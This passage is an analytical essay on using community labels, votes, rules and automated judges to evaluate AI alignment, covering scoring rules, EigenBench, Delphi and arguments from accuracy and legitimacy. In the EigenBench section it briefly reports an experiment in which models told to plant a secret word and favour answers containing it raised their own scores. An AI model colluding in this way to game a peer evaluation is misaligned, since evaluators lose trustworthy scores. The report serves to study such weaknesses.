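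Discussion works well for three of the four causes of disagreement. Someone can point out a slip, supply a missing fact or propose a clearer definition. A group discussing the religious service could quickly agree to assume that the daughter is sixteen and that "acceptable" means "harmless". It might also find that some objectors only wanted the chatbot to mention talking to her first. But the group probably wouldn't settle how much authority parents should have.

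The risk is that people give way because others outnumber them or seem more important. If the evaluator drew panels of five at random from the first community, about 94% would have a majority from group A. If the outnumbered members tended to give way, nearly every panel would return "acceptable", and the labels would show a consensus that doesn't exist. In their 2021 paper, Gordon and colleagues warn that resolving disagreement too aggressively during labelling can hide it even in the raw labels, which makes people's real opinions harder to recover with later corrections.

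There is little evidence on how often this happens in AI evaluation. In a study by Schouten and colleagues, error was the explanation for 21% of the comments when annotators judged whether an implication was positive or negative. But the annotators could see one another's answers while deciding which of their own were errors, so some of the "errors" may have been concessions.

An evaluator can check for conformity by privately recording each person's label before the discussion, just after it, and a few weeks later. People who learned something will probably keep their new label and be able to explain the change, while people who went along with the group may return to their original label. Wikibench lets people revise their individual labels after discussion, so the evaluator would need to save the originals.

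### Five ways to score a verdict

Majority vote treats a 51–49 split the same as unanimity. For most demographic groups in the DICES data, Oesterling and colleagues found rules that identified replies the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Testing a model against majority labels does not penalize it for ignoring those objections.

They suggest adding the minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that the combined set flags anything unsafe under any group's rules. In the invented example, this would probably make the reply "unacceptable", although 74% of people accept it. This approach makes sense where wrongly allowing a reply does far more harm than wrongly blocking it.

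**The full distribution** is the natural reference for a model that estimates how many people would accept a reply. One simple measure is the squared error:

error = (model's estimate − actual share)²

A model that estimates 74% has no error, while one that predicts everyone will accept the reply has a squared error of 0.26², or about 0.07. This scoring rewards accurate estimates of how divided the community is. But a chatbot still has to answer the parent, just as YouTube, in an example from the 2021 paper by Gordon and colleagues, has to decide whether a video can earn advertising money. The distribution also doesn't show who objects, and it would be the same if the 26 objectors were spread evenly across both groups.

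**Separate scores by group** do show this. For each group, the evaluator calculates:

agreement with group = members who gave the model's verdict / members asked

Averaging over all the cases gives the model one score per group. These scores are uncertain when groups are small. In group B, two of the 20 people (10%) accepted the reply, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Members of a group can also disagree with each other, and each person belongs to several groups, so grouping people by age may lead to a different conclusion than grouping them by religion.

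**A chosen jury** makes the weight of each group an explicit decision. In the method that Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed for toxic comments, a practitioner decides how many seats each group gets. A model trained on existing labels predicts how each individual annotator would rate a new comment. The software then draws many juries that fit the seating plan and calculates:

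jury verdict = median, over all the juries, of the average predicted rating within each jury

In the invented example, a 12-seat jury close to the community's proportions would have ten members from group A and two from group B. Its expected acceptance is (10 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 12, or 77%. With six seats each, it is exactly 50%, and moving one seat to either group decides the outcome. Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which helps show when a result depends on how the seats were allocated.

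Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries that a large toxicity dataset implicitly creates. This changed 14% of the classifications, which shows that the choice of jury matters but not that the new verdicts were better. The moderators also controlled the rule for combining votes, and the jurors' votes were predictions.

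**Max-min bridging** scores a verdict by its support in the group that supports it least:

bridging score = min(support in group A, support in group B, …)

A verdict's score here is its lowest support in any group. If 90% of group A and 10% of group B choose "acceptable", and everyone else chooses "unacceptable", both verdicts score 0.10 because each has little support in one of the groups. With two labels, a verdict can score above 0.5 only if most people in every group favour it.

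Max-min bridging is stricter than multiplying the groups' support, the rule Huang and colleagues used for their constitution. Multiplication ranks a statement with 99% support in one group and 60% in the other above a statement with 75% in both (0.59 against 0.56). Max-min bridging ranks the second statement higher because it uses only the lowest support each statement receives (0.75 against 0.60).

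Konya and colleagues combined bridging with a majority test. They kept an objective for their mental health chatbot only if more than 75% of people supported it overall and more than 66% did in the least supportive group. They defined groups by age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, party, income and attitudes to AI, among other things. The lowest support for the final sets of objectives was between 92% and 96%.

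The choice of groups can determine the score. If the evaluator had divided the same 100 people by age and found 74% acceptance in each age band, "acceptable" would have scored 0.74. Using more groups also lowers the score by chance alone. If true support were 80% in each of ten groups of 30 people, the lowest observed figure would typically be about 69%.

The five rules give these results for the invented case:

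| Rule | Model accepts the reply | Model rejects the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Correct | Incorrect |
| Squared error, if the model expects everyone to agree with it (0 is best) | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Agreement with group A / group B | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% |
| Support from a jury with six seats per group | 50% | 50% |
| Max-min bridging | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Guerdan and colleagues prove that two measures can rank systems in opposite orders unless one always rises with the other. An evaluator should therefore choose the rule for measuring agreement before seeing the results, ideally with the community. Publishing separate scores for each group is probably safest, because readers who also know each group's size can work out the majority vote and the bridging score from them.

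When no verdict bridges the groups, the evaluator can mark the case as unresolved or look for a better reply. The chatbot might have asked how old the daughter is and suggested that she and her parent talk about what the service means to each of them. If 80% of group A and 70% of group B accepted that reply, it would score 0.70. Bridging is therefore more useful for choosing among replies than for passing or failing a single one.

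### The ceiling on agreement

Disagreement also limits how well any model can do. A model that gives everyone the same verdict can agree with at most 74 of the 100 people, and it does so by choosing the majority label. Over a whole test, the highest possible agreement with individuals is:

ceiling = average, over all cases, of the share of people who gave the most common label

If half the cases are unanimous and half split 60–40, a model can score at most 80%. A score of 78% is therefore close to the maximum on this test, but it would be 20 points short on a test with a ceiling of 98%.

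If 74 of 100 raters accept a reply and 26 reject it, two raters drawn at random, with replacement, give the same label 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). A model that accepts the reply agrees with a randomly drawn rater 74% of the time, so a model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other.

A 2021 paper by Gordon and colleagues examined Jigsaw's toxicity data, on which models had reached an AUC of 0.95 against the combined labels. The researchers estimated individual annotators' settled answers and used them as the reference to score a hypothetical model that always predicts the combined label correctly. Its AUC was only 0.73. Better models can't remove this limit, because it comes from disagreement among annotators. Scores on object recognition and other classic tasks needed little adjustment.

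A model can exceed the ceiling only by giving different people different verdicts. If it accepted the reply for group A and rejected it for group B, it would agree with 90% of each group. That may be reasonable for private advice to one family, but a forum has to keep or remove a comment for everyone.

Some evaluators might prefer to report a model's score as a share of the ceiling, to avoid penalising it for disagreement it can't resolve. The model that accepts the reply would then score 74 out of a possible 74, or 100%, although 18 of the 20 people in group B think it is wrong.

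## Can archived posts or automated judges stand in for the community?

All of these scores need labels from many people, which take time and money to collect. Hamna and colleagues paid data workers 20 rupees for each evaluation task in Samiksha, their test of health chatbots in India. That is manageable for three models, but they consider purely human evaluation prohibitive for tens of thousands of answers. Evaluators therefore try to replace new labels with what communities have already written or done online, or with scores from language models.

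### Votes as labels

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, whose users vote each other's comments up or down. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) used these votes to build 12,149 test cases covering 6,919 communities. In the main task, a model reads a post, a profile of the community and about four comments that vary in meaning, tone and popularity. It must then pick the comment the community preferred. GPT-4o wrote the profiles from each subreddit's 50 most upvoted posts and each thread's top 20 comments.

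Reddit reveals only a comment's net score, so a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes looks the same as one with 100 and 95. Lin and Wei estimate the two counts from the net score and the proportion of upvotes on the whole post, and then calculate:

preference for a comment = its estimated upvotes / estimated upvotes for all the options

The obvious estimate, which assumes that a comment has the same proportion of upvotes as its post, can make a comment that split the community look like one that hardly anyone voted on. Under a post with 90% upvotes, for example, the comment with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes would appear to have about six votes, nearly all of them up.

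The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, picked the preferred comment 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower in communities with fewer subscribers. Lin and Wei conclude that current models have a limited grasp of community preferences. They may be right, but votes also depend on things other than values. Early comments have longer to collect votes, and a good joke can get more votes than good advice. It is hard to tell whether 40% is poor or close to the best possible without knowing how often community members would pick the preferred comment.

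In another task, models had to identify which community produced a given pattern of votes. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when the researchers hid the votes, and most models kept at least 85% of theirs. They were probably recognising topics and vocabulary, just as a person can tell a knitting forum from a motorcycling forum without knowing what the members of either approve of.

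The study's human check has a similar limitation. Three annotators compared replies that models had written in a community's style, and they nearly always agreed with the majority vote of three automated judges. But the annotators had to judge solely by the community's profile. GPT-4o wrote the profiles and was also one of the judges and one of the models being tested. The check shows that people and models interpret a profile in much the same way, but it doesn't show whether community members would recognise themselves in it.

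Lin and Wei acknowledge that votes are only a proxy for collective preference. Votes are trace data, like the reverts that caused errors in one of Wikipedia's damage detectors, and a user may upvote a comment because it is true or funny, or to annoy the person it answers. Reddit's users were also voting on what other people wrote, so a sarcastic remark about divorce can get the most votes in a thread even though its readers would be appalled to get it from a chatbot.

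### Real and shuffled discussions

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses the replies themselves as the reference, rather than the votes. Five small language models answered 11,528 questions from the subreddit r/AskReddit, and the researchers measured how similar each answer was to every direct reply to the same question, typically 14 replies. The replies date from September 2025, after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

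Similarity scores can be high even when the content of two texts doesn't match. On BERTScore, a common measure that compares texts by the meanings of their words in context, the models scored 85% to 87% against the community's replies. Krishnappa and colleagues also compared each set of replies with the same model's answer to a different question, which kept the length and style of the answers the same and removed only the match in content. These shuffled answers still scored 84%. Cosine similarity between numerical summaries of the texts distinguished real matches from shuffled ones much better, with scores of about 29% and 5%.

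But a shuffled answer is nearly always about something else, so beating it mainly shows that an answer is on topic. If someone asks whether to tip for a takeaway, "always" and "never" would both pass. A stricter baseline would be an answer to the same question that takes the opposite view. Krishnappa and colleagues also used a model that checks whether one text supports or contradicts another. Across the five models tested, replies supported 2% to 4% of the sentences in a model's answers and contradicted 22% to 36%. For two of the five, contradiction was 10 to 12 percentage points more common with the real replies than with the shuffled ones.

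The measures were not much use for choosing a model either. Cosine similarity gave all five models almost the same score. One version of BERTScore seemed to separate them, with a largest gap of 0.63 standard deviations, but this was mostly because short answers scored higher. Adjusting for length reduced the gap to 0.09. Krishnappa and colleagues point out that the five models may be about equally good.

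### Rules and wikis

Communities also leave rules, wikis and guides written to say how members should behave. In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) defend these documents as "legitimate proxies for consultation". A rule that members can read and contest reflects some negotiation between them. In other cases, trusted guardians maintain the rules on members' behalf. Starting from these documents also saves members from explaining the basics to every new research team. Two subreddits, r/AskHistorians and r/ChangeMyView, have published guidelines for researchers that cover privacy and data scraping.

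The defence is part of a broader case for developing and testing AI with online communities. Members know the setting where a system would work, and their discussions show how preferences change. Communities of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of people are large enough to contain conflicts of values but small enough to have ways of handling them. In one hypothetical example, members of a mental health forum can't agree on which topics are harmful, but they agree that posts about past struggles need a warning and that posts encouraging present harm should be removed. A researcher with only a log of removed posts would probably miss that distinction.

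This answers part of the objection to trace data, because a rule against personal attacks states what the people who wrote it think should happen, whereas a vote has to be interpreted. But Zent and colleagues also note that people may want something different from an algorithm than from a person in the same situation. This limits rules as well as votes, since communities wrote most of their rules for human members.

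Zent and colleagues want researchers to use the documents for early design, before they approach members. They concede that the documents are not specific enough for many purposes and don't always come from a democratic process. Their hypothetical example is a system that judges the quality of arguments on r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to change their minds. In the example, the forum's wiki alone improves the system only marginally, and the larger gains come after members start correcting it. This isn't evidence, but it clarifies the proposal, in which the wiki supplies a first draft of the criteria and members still make the judgments.

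### Automated judges and human raters

In Samiksha, two language models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, rated the chatbots' answers on the same four criteria as the human raters. Both models gave nearly every answer close to full marks. The human scores varied about four times as much, relative to their average. Hamna and colleagues report that people marked answers down for missing information, subtle factual errors and weak language that the automated judges tended to overlook.

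Average ratings from the human and automated judges put the three chatbots in broadly the same order, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama 3.1 last. The pairwise comparisons were less consistent. Every judge still put Llama last, but the humans preferred Qwen3 and GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M, when used as a judge, also preferred Qwen3 to its own responses. (One caption in the paper says both automated judges preferred Sarvam-M, but the main text repeatedly contradicts this.) A developer could have used either automated judge to rule out the weakest model, but the choice between the other two would have depended on the judge.

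The judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other and only about 0.13 with the human scores. Noise among the human raters could explain some of this, since random errors weaken any correlation:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of judge × reliability of humans)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random. Hamna and colleagues don't give it for the human raters or the automated judges, but if the two judges are equally reliable, the figure for them must be at least 0.4, or they couldn't correlate at 0.40. The observed 0.13 would then correspond to these underlying correlations:

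| Reliability of human scores | If the judges' reliability is 0.9 | If it is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Low reliability in the human scores is quite possible. The three psychiatrists who rated AI responses on mental health had reliability values between about 0.1 and 0.3. Noise could therefore hide a moderate relationship, but it could hide a strong one only if the human scores were nearly all noise.

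Other details suggest that noise doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The raters were less confident about accuracy than about relevance, so noise should have weakened the correlation most for accuracy. Instead, GPT-4o's correlation with them was higher for accuracy (0.16) than for helpfulness and relevance (0.09), although the difference is small. Random errors also can't easily explain why GPT-4o and the humans preferred different models, because such errors would move Qwen3's share of wins towards half but not past it.

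The 0.13 correlation may show only whether judges and people agree on which questions the chatbots handled well, not whether they agree on which of the three answers to a question is best. Samiksha had 810 questions and 2,430 answers, and the published confidence intervals are as wide as 810 data points would give, so each data point may average the three answers to one question.

Hamna and colleagues propose that automated judges rank and sort large numbers of answers, and that people check the most important or risky ones. This is sensible if the judge can recognise a risky answer. A judge that gives nearly everything full marks will send few of the bad answers to a human, so people should also check a random sample of the answers it approved. Automated judges can do much better with more specific instructions. In the study by Konya and colleagues, GPT-4o reproduced experts' ratings at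 0.84 when it applied detailed rules that experts had written. The conversations in that study were also in English, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement.

### Models judging models

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses no human labels. The evaluator chooses a group of models, a set of questions and a constitution that describes a value such as kindness. Two models answer a question without seeing the constitution. Another model reads the constitution, comments on each answer, and either picks the one that fits better or declares a tie. It isn't told which model wrote which answer. It judges each pair in both orders, and the researchers count a tie if its preference flips.

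From thousands of these comparisons, the researchers estimate how each judge divides its trust among the models, and then solve for scores that satisfy:

score of a model = Σ (score of each judge × that judge's trust in the model)

Judges with higher scores therefore count for more. Suppose there are only two models. Model A assigns 0.7 of its trust to its own answers and 0.3 to B's, while B assigns 0.4 to A's and 0.6 to its own. The scores are then 0.57 for A and 0.43 for B, whereas a plain average would give 0.55 and 0.45. The weighting assumes that a kind model is a good judge of kindness. Chang and colleagues admit the assumption may fail for other traits, such as plain speaking.

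The scores are fairly stable. When five models each wrote a constitution from the same ten conservative principles, the choice of constitution made little difference to the ranking. A model's high rating of itself also doesn't guarantee it a high rank. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness, but the group ranked it sixth of eight.

Chang and colleagues compared the models with seven people, including some of the researchers, who each judged the kindness of answers to about 50 questions. They measured how far apart any two judges were in their trust in the eight models. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, so the researchers suggest that models approximate human judgements about as well as people approximate one another.

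The formula for the first figure, as printed, includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those seven pairings, the average distance between two people is 0.3133 × 49/42, or about 0.37. The models were therefore closer to the people than the people were to each other, but this may be only because the models' verdicts were nearer the middle. The people declared far more ties than the models did, and their ideas of kindness differed so much that they nearly cancelled out. A judge with no preferences, which trusted all eight models equally, might have come just as close to the seven people, so its distance from them would be a useful baseline.

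The comparison also tests the judges individually, although the method's claimed advantage is their consensus. In a smaller exercise with two of the people, the consensus scores generally fell between the two people's scores. This is mildly encouraging, though when two people disagree, a wide range of scores can fall between theirs.

Chang and colleagues also tested the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones, and the resulting ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the right order. This impressive result may not carry over to values. Models that know some physics have a reason to converge on the right answer, but they can converge on a view of kindness because they learned from similar text and human feedback, whether or not a particular community shares that view.

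Another experiment shows how a consensus can go wrong. The researchers told some models to include a secret word in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. The more of these models they added, the higher those models scored. A shared preference for a certain tone or layout could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

Agreement among models is weak evidence of how people would judge. Samiksha's automated judges agreed with each other much more than with the human raters. Three automated judges in the study by Krishnappa and colleagues also agreed closely, with a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.85. But half of the answers they scored had been shuffled, which is easy to spot, and nobody compared their scores with human ratings. If a community writes the constitution, EigenBench can still show how well different models follow it, but only as judged by other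 models using their own understanding of it.

### Checks before a substitute replaces people

Every substitute needs a comparison with fresh judgements from the community it is supposed to represent, on new cases with labels from at least two members each. The details depend on the substitute:

- **Votes and other traces.** Show current members a random sample of archived cases and ask directly whether a chatbot should give each reply. Compare their answers with the votes, separately for small communities.
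- **Rules and wikis.** Have members apply the written rule to new cases and say whether they endorse the result. If they often don't, the rule is out of date or doesn't fit a chatbot.
- **Automated judges.** Check each language and criterion separately, and check whether the judge picks the same model as people do. It also helps to plant errors, such as a wrong dose in a good answer, and see whether the score drops.
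- **Consensus among models.** Compare the final ranking with the community's combined ranking and with a judge that has no preferences. Then repeat the scoring without each developer's models in turn.

These checks can be small. If members prefer one model in 60% of 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, just small enough to distinguish the preference from an even split.

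A judge that fails may still be useful if the evaluator corrects its results using community members' ratings. Suppose the judge approves 95% of 10,000 answers. Members rate a random 300 of them and approve only 70%, while the judge approves 95% of the same 300. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 70%. At best, the fraction of human ratings the judge saves for a given precision is the square of its correlation with people's ratings. A correlation of 0.84 would save about 70%. A correlation of 0.13, if that figure held for individual answers, would save less than 2%, so the evaluator could rely on the community's ratings alone with little extra work.

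## When is agreement with a community evidence of alignment?

Ratings from community members can show how often a model's verdicts match theirs, but whether a close match makes the model aligned is a separate question. One test case is Delphi, a language model that researchers trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday conduct. A user types in a situation and gets a verdict. For example, "helping a friend" is good, but "helping a friend spread fake news" is bad. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of situations it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4.

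Getting from a figure like this to the claim that a model is aligned takes three premises:

1. The labels express the community's considered values.
2. Those values are the right target for the model.
3. The test cases represent the way people will use the model.

If all three premises hold, high agreement indicates alignment. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a predictor of judgements by American participants, most of them educated and white. They don't conclude that Delphi is aligned, and they don't necessarily endorse the labels as correct. But anyone who cites a chatbot's agreement with community ratings as proof of its good values relies on all three premises.

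### Do the labels express considered values?

The first premise concerns construct validity, or whether the labels measure what they should. Johnson and colleagues, who built the rubrics for images of guide canes and sarees, use a social science framework that divides measurement into stages. Researchers first define a vague concept precisely, then build an instrument that fits the definition, and then apply it. Johnson and colleagues involve the community in the definition stage because people can argue about what a word should mean without knowing how the software works. Separating the stages also helps researchers find where a measurement went wrong.

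Some of Delphi's faults come from its definition of morality. Jiang and colleagues counted social conventions as part of morality because some moral psychologists see no coherent line between the two. Under that definition, "rude" is a legitimate verdict on ignoring a phone call. But the definition doesn't explain an example that Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, took from the first Delphi paper, where drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy gets the verdict "It's bad". Drinking it is unwise, but hardly immoral, so a model's agreement with such labels is evidence of knowledge about allergies rather than of alignment.

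The wording of test statements can also distort the results. To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 213 social identities with 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, and 6.07% of those about economic groups such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed the statements to say that people *should* have each right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Most of the rejections may therefore have described how the world treats poor people, which is the normative-empirical conflation that Konya and colleagues warn about.

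People can answer even a clear question in a way they would not endorse on reflection. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most sincerely say yes, but they are answering about their own enjoyment, and some of them might oppose such a model after thinking about the writers.

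Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws on the economist Amartya Sen to point out that people who have had few opportunities often adapt to their situation and come to want less than they are owed. A patient whose doctors have always been brusque, for example, might rate a brusque chatbot as perfectly helpful. One remedy is to aim for what people would want if they were rational and well informed, but nobody can observe those preferences, so the evaluator has to decide how to correct the ones people express. Gabriel adds that even well-informed people can want to harm others.

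### Do the cases represent use?

Delphi's 92.8% was measured on situations from the same collection as its training data. The public used Delphi differently. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) report more than four million queries to the online demonstration. Visitors found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal verdicts, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes before asking anything.

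Visitors trying to get an embarrassing answer aren't typical users either, so neither the 92.8% nor the screenshots on social media show how often the model fails in ordinary use. Measuring that rate would require a random sample of ordinary queries. A model intended for public use would also need to be tested on a separate set of hostile queries.

Even a representative sample does not show what the model will do in a new kind of case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models with judges. Precedents constrain a judge, but several rules may fit them equally well and give different answers in a new case. The judge then has to choose between the rules on grounds such as justice or policy.

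Agreement with past labels also doesn't show which moral principles a model follows. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) examines which moral theories Delphi follows, instead of how often it agrees with people. It mentions that Delphi rates running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Someone who only counts lives would agree with that ranking, and so would someone who thinks that a driver must never deliberately run anyone over, but that killing four people is worse than killing one. They disagree about whether the driver may run over the one person at all, and no number of rankings like this would show which of the two a model resembles.

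### Are the community's values the right target?

Talat and colleagues point out that prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and that most people in some areas share it. Suppose a landlord in one of these areas asks a chatbot to word an advertisement so that Roma families won't apply. The chatbot does so, and 80 of 100 residents label its reply acceptable. Whether their agreement is evidence of alignment depends on how we define alignment.

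If alignment means following **the developer's intentions**, the 80 labels alone are not evidence of it. The reply is a failure if the developer has a rule against helping people discriminate. Residents' labels would show whether the model follows the developer's intentions only where the developer's specification requires deference to local opinion, as it might on forms of address.

**The user's preferences** are also a poor fit. The landlord is no doubt satisfied, but his own reaction is better evidence of that than his neighbours' labels, which are only a rough guide. For a more ordinary request, such as a recipe for a local dish, the neighbours' labels would predict the user's opinion better.

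Agreement with a community is direct evidence of alignment only when the target is **the community's norms**. Gabriel argues that even people who doubt that moral facts exist have a practical reason to care about this target, because shared moral beliefs help a community cooperate and a system that respects them is less likely to disrupt the community's life. However, agreement is direct evidence only about the community that supplied the labels. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States. Both publics strongly supported adjusting AI output for accuracy and safety. They were less keen on adjusting it to correct bias or to portray a better society, especially in Germany. A chatbot that actively counters stereotypes would therefore probably fit American expectations better than German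 ones.

Gabriel prefers **fair principles**. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, because imposing even a correct moral theory on those who reject it would be a form of domination. One of his methods comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. But most of the 80 residents presumably knew they weren't Roma, and they might have answered differently if they could have turned out to be the family looking for a flat. Labels given without a veil are better evidence of fairness when groups with opposed interests agree on them, so the views of the town's Roma residents would matter far more here than the total of 80.

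Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with **standards negotiated for a social role**. A driving system should follow the rules of the road, an assistant should help its user without harming others, and everyone with a stake should have a say in what those standards are. On this view, people's preferences are information about the right standards, but they are not themselves the target of alignment. Much existing practice already fits this description, since developers who ask annotators whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful are asking how well it meets a standard. The residents' labels would be useful if the residents had judged the reply against an agreed standard for letting agents. The labels would still be incomplete, because the 100 residents did not include Roma families in other towns, who may want to move there.

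If alignment means matching **moral truth**, agreement with a community is evidence of alignment only if the community's own moral judgments tend to be true. Gabriel observes that in practice a system can only follow someone's beliefs about value, since there is no way to consult value directly.

### The argument from accuracy

One reason to expect this is that many heads are better than one. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out when that is so. Suppose that 11 judges each decide a yes-or-no question, that each is right with probability *p*, and that they err independently. The majority is right when at least six of them are:

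P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 11. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98%.

The theorem also implies that if each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. When each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority of 11 judges is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 2%. The argument therefore depends on knowing whether the judges are right more than half the time.

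Talat and colleagues deny that wisdom-of-crowds reasoning suits morality at all. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. An ox has one weight, which anyone can check. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat moral questions in the same way, and they criticise Delphi for treating the average view as the correct one. Yet they also say that discrimination against Roma people is unethical even where most people approve of it, so they accept that a majority can be mistaken. The more damaging part of their objection is that moral verdicts cannot be checked independently, as an ox's weight can. Without such a check, an evaluator cannot tell whether the judges are right 60% of the time or 40%.

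Independence is the other weak point. Suppose, as an invented example, that three-quarters of the cases have nothing to do with a prejudice that the judges share, and each judge is right on 75% of these. On the remaining quarter the prejudice applies, and each judge is right only 15% of the time. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but the errors now fall on the same cases:

| | Unaffected cases | Cases that touch the prejudice | All cases |
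|---|---|---|---|
| **One judge is right** | 75% | 15% | 60% |
| **A majority of 11 is right** | 97% | 0.3% | 72% |
| **A majority of a very large crowd is right** | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 75% |

If independent judges were each right 60% of the time, the accuracy of their majority verdict would approach 100% as their number grew. The majority verdict of these judges can't get past 75%, and adding more judges makes it more likely to be wrong about the people they are prejudiced against. A summary score would not reveal the problem, because the overall figure of 72% is close to the 75% that Condorcet's theorem gives for 11 independent judges.

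The argument from accuracy is therefore strongest when there is a separate reason to trust the judges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people most directly affected by a harm also tend to know more about its effects. This fits the study in which disabled raters picked out condescending remarks more sharply than other raters. But this reasoning supports asking the people who know the subject, who may be a small part of the community.

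### The argument from legitimacy

A different argument for community labels is that affected people are entitled to decide, whether or not they decide well. If a clinic's patients don't want its chatbot to mention their weight unless they ask, the chatbot shouldn't, even if a doctor could show that reminders would do them good.

*AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers by Taiwan's former digital minister, supports its argument with an example from Taiwan. In 2024, fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of well-known people, including the head of Nvidia, to sell fake investments to Taiwanese Facebook users. The government sent 200,000 text messages and assembled 447 citizens who mirrored the population by age, education, region and occupation. They deliberated in groups of ten about what to do. Within months, new laws had unanimous support in parliament, and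 according to the commentary, the scam advertisements were gone by 2025.

This account comes from someone who was in the government at the time, and the disappearance of the advertisements shows at most that the policy worked. The citizens would have had just as strong a right to a say if the fraud had continued. The details of the process matter more for legitimacy. The participants knew what they were deciding, heard one another's reasons and passed their conclusions to an elected parliament that could change the law again.

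Talat and colleagues object that Delphi's crowdworkers had no control over what the model did with their judgements. They call this "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majorities but gives nobody a chance to argue. They also worry about who is accountable for the model's verdicts. A crowdworker can defend or withdraw an opinion, but no particular person holds the opinions the model produces. Moral views change through dissent, as American views of slavery and homosexuality did, so a model that matches one year's labels could hold back later changes.

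Jiang and colleagues' main answer is that Delphi is descriptive. It predicts what a certain group of Americans would say and doesn't prescribe what is right. Talat and colleagues agree that such a model could give much the same results as polling the people who supplied its data, but they object to what happens when the model gives someone its prediction. A visitor who asks Delphi about an action and reads "It's wrong" has received a moral verdict. If the answer read "most of our annotators would call this wrong", the visitor could ask who the annotators were and whether to care. Similarly, evaluators endorse residents' views when they report that a model "gives the right answer 90% of the time" instead of reporting only that it "agrees with 90% of residents".

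The two arguments also support different ways of collecting labels. Having people judge separately helps accuracy because it stops one confident speaker from spreading an error to everyone. Legitimacy requires that people meet, hear objections and be able to revise the result. Recording private labels before the discussion gives an evaluator some of each benefit and also helps to detect conformity.

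If a label turns out to rest on a false belief, someone who relies on the community because they think its members judge accurately should drop the label, but someone who thinks the community is entitled to choose the label should give its members the new information and let them decide.

### When the local norm is unjust

The landlord's case is difficult for the argument from legitimacy. If residents are entitled to decide even when they are wrong, then it seems the chatbot should help keep Roma families out. Defenders of community labels have several replies.

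One view is that rights limit what any community may decide. Gabriel argues that technology may need built-in constraints against oppressive practices, even where those practices are popular. He suggests basing these constraints on human rights because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer support for them, though for different reasons. This would rule out the landlord's advertisement but would not settle most cases in a typical evaluation, such as how much authority parents should have over a teenager who wants to skip a religious service. Gabriel acknowledges that rights forbidding harm have wide support but apply in few situations, and that adding rights to goods and services would guide a system in more situations but with less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, so somebody has to work out what they require of a chatbot.

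Another answer to the objection is that the majority is not the whole community. Roma residents also belong to the town, and any rule that gives them real weight would change the verdict. Under max-min bridging, for instance, the AI's reply would fail if most Roma residents rejected it, even if everyone else approved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss stronger measures, including a veto for people with a special claim. In their example about copyrighted stories, copyright holders could block what most users would enjoy.

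This reply is good but incomplete, because the landlord can say that the decision affects him too and ask for a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that standards need a justification that none of the people concerned could reasonably reject. But deciding which objections are reasonable takes moral judgement, which a voting rule can't provide. Minority votes also don't help when the minority has adapted to its treatment or is absent because of it. For example, a town that has kept Roma families out for decades may have no Roma residents to ask.

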